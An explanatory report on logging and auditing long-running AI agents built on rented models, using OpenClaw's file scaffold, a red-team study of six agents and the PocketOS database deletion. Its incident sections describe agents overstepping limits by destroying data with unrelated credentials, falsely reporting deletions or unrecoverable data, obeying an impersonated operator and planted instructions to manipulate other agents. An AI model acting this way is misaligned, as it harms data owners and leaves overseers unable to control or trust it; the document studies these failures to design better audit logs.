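# Logging and auditing long-running AI agents built on closed third-party models

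## What a persistent agent scaffold is and which parts its builder can see

A persistent agent scaffold is the set of files, prompts and programs that turns a language model into an agent that can work for days or months. The model alone takes in text and returns text, and it usually keeps nothing between requests. The scaffold provides continuity by saving notes to disk and including them in the next request. It also runs the commands the model writes and starts new requests on a timer when no human has asked for anything. Many writers call it a "harness".

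The builder, who writes the scaffold, often rents the model from another company, the provider, which runs it on its own computers. The scaffold reaches the model at an endpoint, meaning a network address and a model name. A model is closed if customers cannot download or inspect its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine its answers. The operator runs a particular agent and can change its permissions; *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls this person the owner. When an agent deletes the wrong file or writes to the wrong person, the provider, builder and operator each hold a different part of the evidence.

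Agents of this kind spread in early 2026. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) links the growth to the release of OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people run on their own machines and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. The systems that grew up around it have memory that lasts between sessions, tools such as a command line and web access, and a connection to messaging apps. OpenClaw is a convenient example because its code and documentation are public, but it changes quickly. In September, InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that version 2.0 had changed memory, automations and security. Descriptions from the first half of the year are therefore partly out of date.

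### The files that make up the agent

An OpenClaw agent lives in one folder, the workspace, which holds plain text files in Markdown format. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the main ones in November 2026 were these:

- SOUL.md: persona, tone and boundaries.
- AGENTS.md: operating instructions, including how to use memory. Notes on local tools, which once had their own file, now form a section here.
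- USER.md and IDENTITY.md: the operator's preferences, and the agent's name and style.
- MEMORY.md: a curated list of lasting facts and decisions, meant for private sessions and not for group chats.
- A folder of daily notes, one dated file per day.

At the start of a session, the model has no information from the previous session except what the scaffold restores. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* includes this explanation for the model: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity."

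The model's context is the text it receives in one request. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a paper on attacks against agent memory, writes the starting context as C₀ = W ∥ u, where W is the content of the workspace files, u is the user's instruction, and ∥ means that the scaffold joins the two end to end. Real requests also include the earlier conversation, descriptions of the available tools, and fixed sections that OpenClaw writes itself. They mostly leave out the daily notes, which the model searches or opens with a tool when it needs them.

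W can also differ from the files on disk. By default, OpenClaw cuts any workspace file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, with a separate limit of 4,000 for USER.md, so the model may receive only part of a long MEMORY.md. Sources also disagree on when OpenClaw inserts the files. Its *Agent runtime* describes this happening on the first turn of a new session, whereas the May 2026 version of its *System prompt* and the account by Shapira and colleagues have it on every turn. If somebody changes AGENTS.md at noon in the middle of a session, a turn at one o'clock would use the old instructions under the first description and the new ones under the second. A stored copy of the text sent to the model would show which it received.

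The agent can change these files too. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which compares agent designs by reading their source code, found that in the June version of OpenClaw the host program controls which files go into the context, how much of each to include, and when to shorten the history. The model can write the contents of the files, including AGENTS.md, which holds the agent's own instructions. A sentence in that file may come from the default template, from the operator, or from the model after it read an email, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. The safety instructions in the prompt don't enforce anything either. OpenClaw's documentation calls them advisory and refers operators who want hard limits to tool permissions, approvals and sandboxing (running commands in a closed-off environment).

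It is less clear how much agents do with this freedom. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page by Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind the study by Shapira and colleagues, says the lab's agents installed an email bridge on their own and wrote a startup script after a restart wiped out their browser's libraries. But the paper reports that setting up the email accounts took significant human help, and that the agents mostly asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. The agents in the study ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 in February 2026.

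### The timer that starts the agent

A chatbot runs only when somebody types. OpenClaw first got around this with the heartbeat, a request that the scaffold sent automatically, every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login). In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described a fixed prompt that pointed the model to a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and ended with "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK." The scaffold silently dropped that reply, but any other reply could lead to a message or an action. Because HEARTBEAT.md was an ordinary workspace file, the agent could rewrite its own checklist.

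By late November 2026 OpenClaw had replaced its separate heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes. Setup creates one such job, which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation and waits until the agent is idle. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while running. Each job has a private notepad, its "scratch", which the agent can update during a run. If the model has nothing to report, it returns NO_REPLY. Papers and other products still use the name "heartbeat". In Nous Research's Hermes agent, the heartbeat prompt enters the conversation as a normal user turn, according to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

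The Proactive check is one of many jobs an operator can set up. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists jobs that run once at a given time, at a fixed interval, on a calendar pattern (cron, after the Unix scheduler), when a watched command ends, or when a long-running program prints new lines. In some recurring jobs, the agent can propose when its next check should happen, within limits set by the operator in the job's settings. The scheduler is conventional software. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it runs in the Gateway, OpenClaw's central process, and not inside the model.

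### One check, from timer to memory

Suppose the scratch of the Proactive check contains the line "look for urgent unread mail", and the half hour is up.

The timer fires on the operator's machine, and the Gateway checks whether the job may run at this hour and whether the agent is idle. Only the scaffold can record this step, since no request has left the machine. But its record is incomplete. When a recurring job falls outside its permitted hours, OpenClaw marks it as skipped but adds no run to the job's history, so an empty stretch in that history could mean either that the job was skipped or that the Gateway was switched off.

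Next, the scaffold assembles the context from the workspace files, the job's prompt and scratch, and the conversation so far. Again, only the scaffold can record where each passage came from. The provider receives the finished text and cannot tell which paragraphs the operator wrote and which the agent added later. It may not even know that no human was present. For example, OpenClaw sent its old heartbeat prompt as a user message, and only an internal flag distinguished it from a message a person had typed.

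The scaffold can save a copy of the request when sending it to the endpoint, and the provider can save one when it arrives, but the two may differ. For example, OpenClaw can hand a turn to Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, which may add instructions, memories and environment details to the text it receives from OpenClaw. OpenClaw's developers keep sample prompts for testing this route and warn that the samples are not byte-for-byte captures of what OpenAI receives. A builder who wants the exact request has to record it at the last point before it leaves the machine.

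The model computes its reply on the provider's servers, and only the provider could record what happens there, including any filtering or hidden reasoning. In this case the reply is a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to fetch unread mail. The scaffold and the provider both have the text of the call, but the operator hasn't seen anything yet.

The scaffold then decides whether to carry out the call. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, reports that the software can hold risky calls until a human approves them and can run commands in a sandbox. The scaffold is responsible for recording any approval the operator gives. If the call goes ahead, the mail service receives a login and a query, and can log both with its own clock. These logs are the most independent evidence in the chain for an investigator, because they are on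 a machine that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

The scaffold receives the mail and puts it into a second request. The provider first sees the result in this request, and sees only what the scaffold included. One message looks important, so the model returns another tool call, this time to append a line to today's notes, and the scaffold writes the file. The session transcript, which OpenClaw stores in a database outside the workspace, records this call but not edits an operator makes to the same file by hand. The file has a version history only if somebody has set up Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, and commits the changes.

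A third request contains confirmation that the write succeeded, and the model returns NO_REPLY, so the operator gets no message on their phone. The agent has read private mail and changed its own memory, but someone following only the chat window would see neither action. Under the old heartbeat, OpenClaw's web interface likewise hid the prompts and the "OK" replies, though the transcript could keep them for audit. If every check took three requests like this one, a job running around the clock would make 144 requests a day, with nobody watching most of them.

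### Who can see what

The table sorts the evidence from such a run by who is in a position to record it.

| Evidence | Builder, through the scaffold | Provider | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, workspace files, approvals | Yes | Only text that enters a request | No |
| Text sent to the model | Yes, if recorded at the last step | Yes | No |
| Text returned by the model | Yes | Yes | No |
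| Tool results | Yes | Once the scaffold forwards them | Its own side only |
| Weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) | No | Yes | No |
| Provider-side instructions and filters | No | Yes | No |
| Server state: model version, hardware, settings | No | Yes | No |

"Yes" means that the party could record the item, not that anyone did. With software like OpenClaw, the builder decides what the program can record, but the records are stored on the operator's disk.

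The builder can see only part of the choice of model. An OpenClaw configuration names a provider and a model, so the builder knows what the scaffold requested. That request can change during a long run, because OpenClaw can fall back to another model in its configuration if the provider withdraws the default, and the agent can use a tool to change the model setting for a session. The builder can't see what the provider actually ran under the requested name, so that belongs in the table's last row. A builder who ran an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 on their own hardware could inspect its weights and activations, but one who rented it from a third party would see little more than a customer of a closed model.

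Commercial agents divide the roles differently. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents its Dots as proactive assistants with ongoing responsibilities. They became available worldwide on the ChatGPT Plus plan on December 2, 2026. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices a price drop on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Dots ran on OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra at their September launch. In that arrangement, OpenAI is both provider and builder, and could in principle record every row of the table except the outside service's own logs. The user grants the permissions but does not run the software, so they hold only part of the operator's role.

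Constantin's *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent* (2026) reports that Instinct, a startup whose agent phones businesses on its user's behalf, raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation in September. The agent has its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer, and can pursue a goal for months. It is uncertain whose models Instinct uses. ClawBeat's *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026), a second-hand summary of a newsletter, describes off-the-shelf models with some fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). In an interview in 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), the founder, Noah Shinn, described building the company's own inference pipeline, the software that runs models at scale, but this does not establish who trained the models. If some of them are closed and rented, the same rows are blank for Instinct as for any OpenClaw user,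 and far more customers depend on Instinct.

### Logging, monitoring and auditing

Logging means storing an ordered record of what the agent received and did, without evaluating it. In the mail check, the logger saves the three requests, the three replies, the tool results and the changed file.

Monitoring means examining events while the agent runs, early enough to intervene. A person or a program might hold a tool call for approval, or raise an alarm when the agent edits AGENTS.md at an unusual hour. Monitoring can work without a log. For example, a filter can block a dangerous command without storing anything, although nobody could later establish what the command was.

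Auditing usually comes afterwards, when an auditor reconstructs the agent's behaviour from the evidence, checks it against rules and assigns responsibility. A month after the mail check, for example, an auditor might ask whether the agent had permission to copy a sentence from a private email into its memory, and who gave that permission. The auditor needs the instructions as they stood that night, which may differ from those now in the workspace, and needs to know whether the operator or the agent wrote them.

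## What went wrong when such agents ran for weeks

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to break six OpenClaw agents, then published the chat logs and session transcripts. Readers can compare what an agent wrote in chat with what happened on its machine, and in several cases the two don't match.

Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a Discord account, access to a ProtonMail mailbox, and its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock and had a 20-gigabyte disk. The agents could run any shell command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. Their first job was to send greeting emails to members of the lab, for which they were given only the members' names. After that the researchers could try whatever they liked.

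Something went wrong in ten of the study's sixteen cases. In the other six, the agents cooperated usefully or turned an attack away. An agent named Ash gave a researcher who had no authority over it a list of 124 emails, most of them other people's. Another, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but then handed over the full email that contained it. Some problems arose without an attacker. An agent told to check email and respond when appropriate kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers spent several days rewording that instruction.

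### The secret that stayed in the mailbox

A researcher who was not Ash's operator asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed. It then announced in a public Discord channel that it would reply by email only, which revealed to everyone there that it had a secret. The researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, and as the researcher kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account on its machine. It called this the "nuclear" option and asked for confirmation.

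Ash reported "Email account RESET completed" and claimed the secret was gone. But it had erased only the email setup on its own machine. The message was still on Proton's servers, and Ash's operator, Chris Wendler, saw it when he opened the mailbox on the web. Ash could no longer read its mail, and Wendler had to reinstall the software by hand. The next day he asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash included the phrase "Nuclear options work" in its post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

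A log kept by the scaffold might well have supported Ash's claim of deletion. It would show that a reset command ran and finished, because the reset did work on that machine. Only the mailbox at Proton showed that the claim was false, so an auditor who relied on the agent's log alone could have accepted the deletion as real.

### Background processes with no end

The tests of endless loops grew out of a false alarm. The operator of two agents, Ash and Flux, mistakenly thought they were answering each other without end and took Flux down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages to continue.

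The researchers then tried to cause a loop on purpose. One asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The next request was for Ash to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md and watch that same file for signs of going stale, so every check would change the file. Ash wrote two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that would scale better.

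In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's posts. They did so for about an hour on February 8, designed a protocol for coordinating agents during that time, and then ended their relay jobs without human help. Flux had also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The "Setup Complete!" message was accurate but omitted that a passing request in a chat had left scripts running indefinitely on the operator's server. The session transcript should contain the text of these scripts, since Ash created them with tool calls, and the text shows that they have no stop condition. The transcript doesn't show whether a script is still running a week later, because a background script of this kind sends nothing to the model. To find out, someone has to list the processes on the machine.

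### Names erased from the memory files

Ash posted an account of its first week of emailing people that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, objected in the public channel. Ash first offered to redact the name, but Alex dismissed this and each later remedy as too little. As Alex kept pressing, Ash removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from MEMORY.md and its daily notes, and said that "the record is gone".

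A second researcher then noticed that Ash had acknowledged knowing Alex in a separate private conversation. According to Shapira and colleagues, the names were no longer in the files, but the current session's context still contained the full conversation. Ash explained this accurately, but by then the explanation looked like an evasion.

The Git version history probably held a third copy of the names. Ash had refused to show the whole of MEMORY.md but offered the Git diff of its changes, which shows removed lines. If Ash could produce that diff, the names were still in the version history. They had been deleted from the current files, but they remained in the session and very likely in the version history. The paper does not explain how the private conversation and the public one shared a context. A stored copy of each request to the model would show which session still contained the names.

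Alex then demanded that Ash leave the server. Ash agreed, although only an administrator could remove it. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote. It couldn't stop because it had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. After more than an hour, Wendler told Ash that the server was Ash's own, and Ash replied that it would stay.

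### The false operator

Discord users can change their display names but not their user IDs. One researcher, whom Ash had already refused several times, changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's operator, and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID was not its operator's and refused.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The new session began without the earlier conversation, so the context contained no warning about this person, and Ash accepted them as its operator because of the name and tone. It went along with requests to shut down, wipe its memory and configuration files, take a new name and give someone else administrative access. The paper describes the files as deleted in one place and modified in another.

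After such an attack, the agent's account of itself is worthless as evidence, because a new session loads whatever the files contain. In this case, the altered files gave the agent's name as Amber. An auditor can detect the forgery only by comparing the files with something the attacker did not control, such as the Discord user ID or an older copy of the files.

Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an online dashboard of the Markdown edits that Ash, Doug and Mira made, includes three complete versions of MEMORY.md from around the time of the attack. One dates from February 4, a week before the attack, and the other two come from the attack session on February 11, ten minutes apart. In the last version, Ash is still called Amber and the text is still the attacker's. Ash returned to its old name in a separate recovery session, but the dashboard shows no overwrite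 of MEMORY.md from that session.

This gap could have arisen because Wendler restored MEMORY.md by hand, or because a shell command restored an older version from Git. Either would have changed the file without an entry in the edit record. The name may instead have come back through another file, such as IDENTITY.md, in which case the attacker's text could have stayed in MEMORY.md for later sessions to load. An auditor would need to know which of these happened before declaring the agent clean. The edit record doesn't show this, but the published logs include the recovery session, which may.

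Edit records can also miss changes to linked content, as a different attack on Ash showed. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, kept it on a GitHub page that the researcher could edit, and had Ash store the link in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays" to the page with instructions for each, including one on which Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but after the researcher reworded the instructions, it eventually complied in every case. It also removed people from the server because the constitution listed them as banned. The link in the memory file could stay the same throughout, so an investigator would need the text Ash fetched on each occasion to see how the instructions changed.

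### How much there was to read

The Agents of Chaos dashboard counts 707 edits to Markdown files, including 71 to MEMORY.md, in 335 sessions over 22 days. (Its introduction gives the figure as 707 files, but the counter is for edits.) The three agents together averaged about 32 edits a day, which one person could read.

On February 1, the agent Ash made 2,489 tool calls in three sessions. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each call would need almost seven hours to review that one day of one agent's activity. By February 4, Ash was running 48 sessions in one day.

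### The agents that ran on Claude

Ash, which was involved in all four main cases above, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the lab used through its developer, Moonshot AI. Moonshot's service cut off some of Quinn's answers with an "unknown error". Doug and Mira ran on Claude, so they are more direct evidence for closed models.

One of Mira's promises had the same problem as Ash's. A researcher had asked both agents to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When Doug read Mira's summary of its day, it posted a warning that the requests looked like social engineering, an attempt to manipulate the agent into giving something away. Mira replied that it had learned its lesson and would stop complying with such requests from that person. Shapira and colleagues couldn't find the new policy in Mira's memory files. In a later session, without that conversation in its context,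 Mira might well have complied again.

Both agents also filled up storage without telling their operator. A researcher asked each of them to remember all their conversations, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and after the tenth the mail server stopped working properly. The operator knew what was happening because he was monitoring the server's storage, not because of anything the agents wrote.

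### How far this evidence goes

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, for which one example is enough, and did not try to estimate rates. They also did not document every failed attempt. Several researchers had tried to pose as an agent's operator without success before one of them succeeded. The ten vulnerabilities found in two weeks are therefore little guide to what an ordinary user should expect.

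The lab also ran the agents in a way that OpenClaw's developers advise against. Their security guidance is that untrusted people should not be able to message an agent directly, and the lab's agents had wider permissions than the defaults. Following the guidance would have kept the false "Chris" out, but it would have done less to prevent the false reports. If an operator asks an agent to delete an email and the agent has no tool for it, the agent can still clear the local software and report success.

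It is less certain how much the agents did without prompting. According to the paper, humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their operators told them to. Such jobs often failed to run until the lab upgraded OpenClaw partway through. Yet the Agents of Chaos dashboard credits the agents with long documents that no researcher had asked for, including a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook by Ash and a long essay by Doug and Mira on how autonomous agents think. Both could be true if a researcher's message started a session and the agent then went further than asked. Settling this would require a log of what triggered each session.

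The published logs are also a poor basis for an audit, because the agents under examination chose what to remove. Doug and Mira cleaned up and redacted copies of their own session logs and sent them to Wendler with little involvement from their operator, according to the study website of Shapira and colleagues.

Summaries made from the logs can also be wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built the website from the paper and the logs in about eight hours, with Wendler directing and reviewing the work. In one of its summaries, Ash destroys its "entire mail server" to protect the secret, but according to the paper, Ash wiped its local email setup and the mailbox at Proton was unharmed. In another, Ash gives in to Alex after more than twelve "principled refusals", whereas the paper describes an apology and an offer to redact at the start. Because the summaries exaggerate, anyone relying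 on the study for a detail should check the transcript.

### The PocketOS deletion

Two months later, a coding agent on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's live data. The agent was doing a routine task and had not been running for weeks, so the incident is weak evidence about long deployments. But both the company and its hosting provider published detailed accounts of it.

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used that token, which Crane had created to manage web domains, to send a single request to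 Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a written confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterward, in answer to a question. A model can give a plausible explanation based on the conversation and the rules in its prompt, even if that explanation doesn't match what produced the action. The deletion request is much better evidence. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab quoted the same command as Crane, so the two sides agree on what the agent did.

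Crane complained that every Railway token had full access and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup process made it easiest to create one with too much access. Abdelwahab also acknowledged that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the web dashboard, while one made through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

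Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, and pointed to Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, while people were arriving to collect their cars, he helped the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But the data still existed. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site.

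Crane announced on Sunday that he had the data back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). By then more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions and an old part of Railway's interface that lacked the delay. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its April 30 article included no reply from either.

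An agent can also wrongly report that lost data is unrecoverable. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. He could not tell whether the agent had made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

In November 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

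## What a log of an agent's actions has to contain

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. In their analysis, an auditor has to establish what happened and in what context, whether the agent broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Even a very long log can leave any of these questions unanswered.

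### Five conditions and how to measure them

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under examination, c is its context, ν is the ruling ("comply" or "violate"), r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the log from tampering. Each part depends on a different condition, each with two measures.

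| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary fields recorded for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the log; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules the log can decide; delay between a violation and the point where the log reveals it |
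| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of protection, from 0 (none) to 3 (digitally signed); time needed to verify the log |

One measure isn't enough to assess a log, because a log can include every action but omit details needed to reconstruct them. Suppose an agent sends ten emails, and the log stores only the time and the tool name for each. All ten actions appear, so coverage is 1. If reconstructing an email also requires the recipient, the text and the mail server's response, the log has two of the five necessary fields, and what Nian and colleagues call record fidelity is 0.4. An auditor can tell when the ten emails were sent, but not who they were addressed to or what they said.

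Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the log records phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. In the case of the disclosed information, a policy check might have blocked the agent's first draft. The agent might then have rewritten it, and an employee might have approved the new version. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the email was a routine message or a second attempt to get past the check. A log that misses one phase in ten could be missing a single step or a thousand, so the length of the gaps matters too.

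These measures need an independent count of what happened. A builder can get one in a test run, but an auditor usually can't after an incident. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. If a phase is missing from the log, either it didn't occur or nobody recorded it, so they suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary. Gaps in OpenClaw's job history are ambiguous in the same way.

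Responsibility often runs through a chain from the user to the agent, then to a skill (an add-on with instructions or code), a tool and an outside service. A log that records only the last program to act leaves out most of this chain.

A system counts as auditable if it meets minimum values for seven of the ten measures. The other three (the delay, the average chain length and the verification time) describe the quality of an audit and the effort it takes. Nian and colleagues don't explain how to choose the minimum values and have not yet fully audited a deployed system using all five conditions.

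### When one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues write the third outcome as ⊥ and give a sufficient condition for it. Let π be a rule that a program can check, F the set of fields needed to check it, and S the steps of the run whose records could help. If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then π is undecidable, because deciding it requires every field in F to appear somewhere in those records.

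A log that records the time, recipient, full text and delivery result of every email, but not approvals, can't show whether an agent followed the rule "no email leaves without approval". For an email sent at 14:08, the record would be the same whether the operator approved it at 14:07, never saw it, or rejected it before the agent sent it anyway. Logging more emails in this format or analyzing them better wouldn't help, because the log would still lack the approval information.

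If the log also has a field that the scaffold must always fill in, with either an approver and a time or the word "none", the auditor can tell that the 14:08 email complied and that another, marked "none", did not. If the field were missing, the auditor could not tell whether anyone had approved the email.

The proposition covers only logs in which the field is missing everywhere. If the log recorded approval for the first email but not for the second, the proposition would not apply, but nobody could tell whether the second email complied. So builders should check that each record that needs the field has it, not just that the format allows it.

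The log entry for an approval also has to show who gave it and what text they approved. The agent Ash accepted a stranger as its operator because of a display name, so the entry should record the approver's user ID. If an agent can edit the draft after approval, the log should show which version the approver saw.

A program cannot check some rules even when the log contains every field. It can check "No call to an outside network after reading customer data, unless a filter has run" if the log labels the data and the filter, but "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" requires a judgment about meaning. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

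### Eight fields for one email

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives a more concrete format, in which a recorder stores each action with eight fields. In the example below, a scheduled check has found an email in which a supplier asks about a delivery, and the agent replies.

| Field | What it holds | For this email |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Send an email to the supplier: "Tuesday at 10 suits us" |
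| Policy evaluation | Rules checked, their version and verdicts | "Outgoing email needs approval", version 3: refer to a human |
| Human approval | Approver, time and the prompt shown | The operator's user ID, 14:07, and the draft as displayed |
| Execution | What ran, with exact parameters | The mail request, including a signature that the mail tool added |
| Effects | The observable result | The mail server accepted the message and returned its ID |
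| Context provenance | Sources used, with their hashes, and the environment | The supplier's email and a calendar entry; live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, tools and skills | The installed OpenClaw release and its mail tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None, because the timer started this run |

Intent and execution have separate fields because a tool can change what the model proposed, as it did here by adding a signature. The effects field records the observed outcome without the agent's interpretation. But this record is only as accurate as the result the tool returns, so Ash's email reset would have appeared here as a success.

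Context provenance matters most when a document contains hidden instructions. If the supplier's email had contained an instruction to forward the operator's calendar, an investigator could start from the forwarding and follow the hashes back to that email. The intent field excludes the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

To test whether the structure helps, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and compared searching by field with ordinary text searches of a plain log. One question was which safety check had evaluated a destructive command. The text search returned 79 matches, of which one was right, a precision (the share of results that are correct) of 0.013. A second question was whether another agent had delegated the action. Searching for the word "delegation" returned all 13 delegation events, of which one was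 relevant, a precision of 0.077. Searching by field had a precision of 1.0 for both questions.

The size of that gap is weak evidence about real investigations. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and knew which fields held the answers, and their comparison was with plain text logs, not an established monitoring product. An experienced investigator would probably try better search terms than "delegation". The result does show the kind of work a plain log creates, since somebody has to read the other 78 matches.

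Recording took little time and storage in the same tests. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for the plain log.

### What to add when the model is closed

None of the eight fields identifies the model, because code provenance covers only software that the builder can hash. For each request to a rented model, the log therefore needs some further items:

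- **The exact model name**, both as requested and as returned. A general name may stand for a series of dated versions, and OpenClaw can switch to a fallback model during a run. The returned name is still the provider's own statement.
- **The request settings**, such as temperature (which controls randomness), maximum length and any seed. Without them, nobody can repeat the request under the same conditions.
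- **The provider's identifier for the request or response.** If the provider keeps records, this lets both sides find the same exchange.
- **The full context, or a hash of it**, taken as the request leaves the machine.
- **The versions of the instruction files**, including AGENTS.md, which the agent can rewrite between two requests.

A hash of the context takes up little space and keeps private text out of the log, but nobody can recover the context from it. It can only confirm that a given text is the one the model received. If the builder rebuilds the context from old files and gets one space wrong, the hashes won't match and won't show where the difference is.

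Storing the full text for a single agent takes little space. At OpenClaw's default limit of 60,000 characters, the workspace files would add about 8.6 million characters a day over 144 requests, or under 9 megabytes of plain English text. The conversation and tool results would add more. Saving each version of a file once and referring to it by its hash afterwards would reduce the total considerably. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because the full text contains people's mail.

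An action can also depend on a decision made weeks earlier. Suppose the operator decided in March that the agent could answer suppliers without asking. The approval field for an email in May would then be "none", and an auditor who didn't know about the March decision would wrongly report a violation. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose logging such decisions as separate events in the same sequence as the technical records. They distinguish approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control) and attestations (statements that, for example, an evaluation is complete). Each event records who made the decision, why, what it covers and any conditions.

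Ojewale and colleagues treat prompts, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, so that every change has a recorded author and time. One of their examples is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When a complaint arrives months later, investigators need to know which prompt template and settings were live that day and who approved them. In many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files, tickets and email threads.

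Their format was designed to cover a model from training to deployment, but Nian and colleagues point out that it lacks events for tool calls, retries and handoffs. A developer using a third-party model could use the format to record permissions and configuration, and use the eight fields to record individual actions.

### Why the scaffold should write the record

Ordinary code that copies every tool call to a log produces better evidence than notes the agent writes itself, such as the daily notes OpenClaw agents keep. The model learns the outcome of a tool call only from what the scaffold sends back. The provider's response ID isn't part of the text it generates, and it knows the time only if the context includes it. Its statements can also be false, as when Mira announced a new policy that researchers couldn't find in its memory files. And an attacker who hides instructions in an email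 can tell the model to leave something out of its notes. Those instructions have no direct effect on the logging code, although an agent with full access to the machine might alter the log later.

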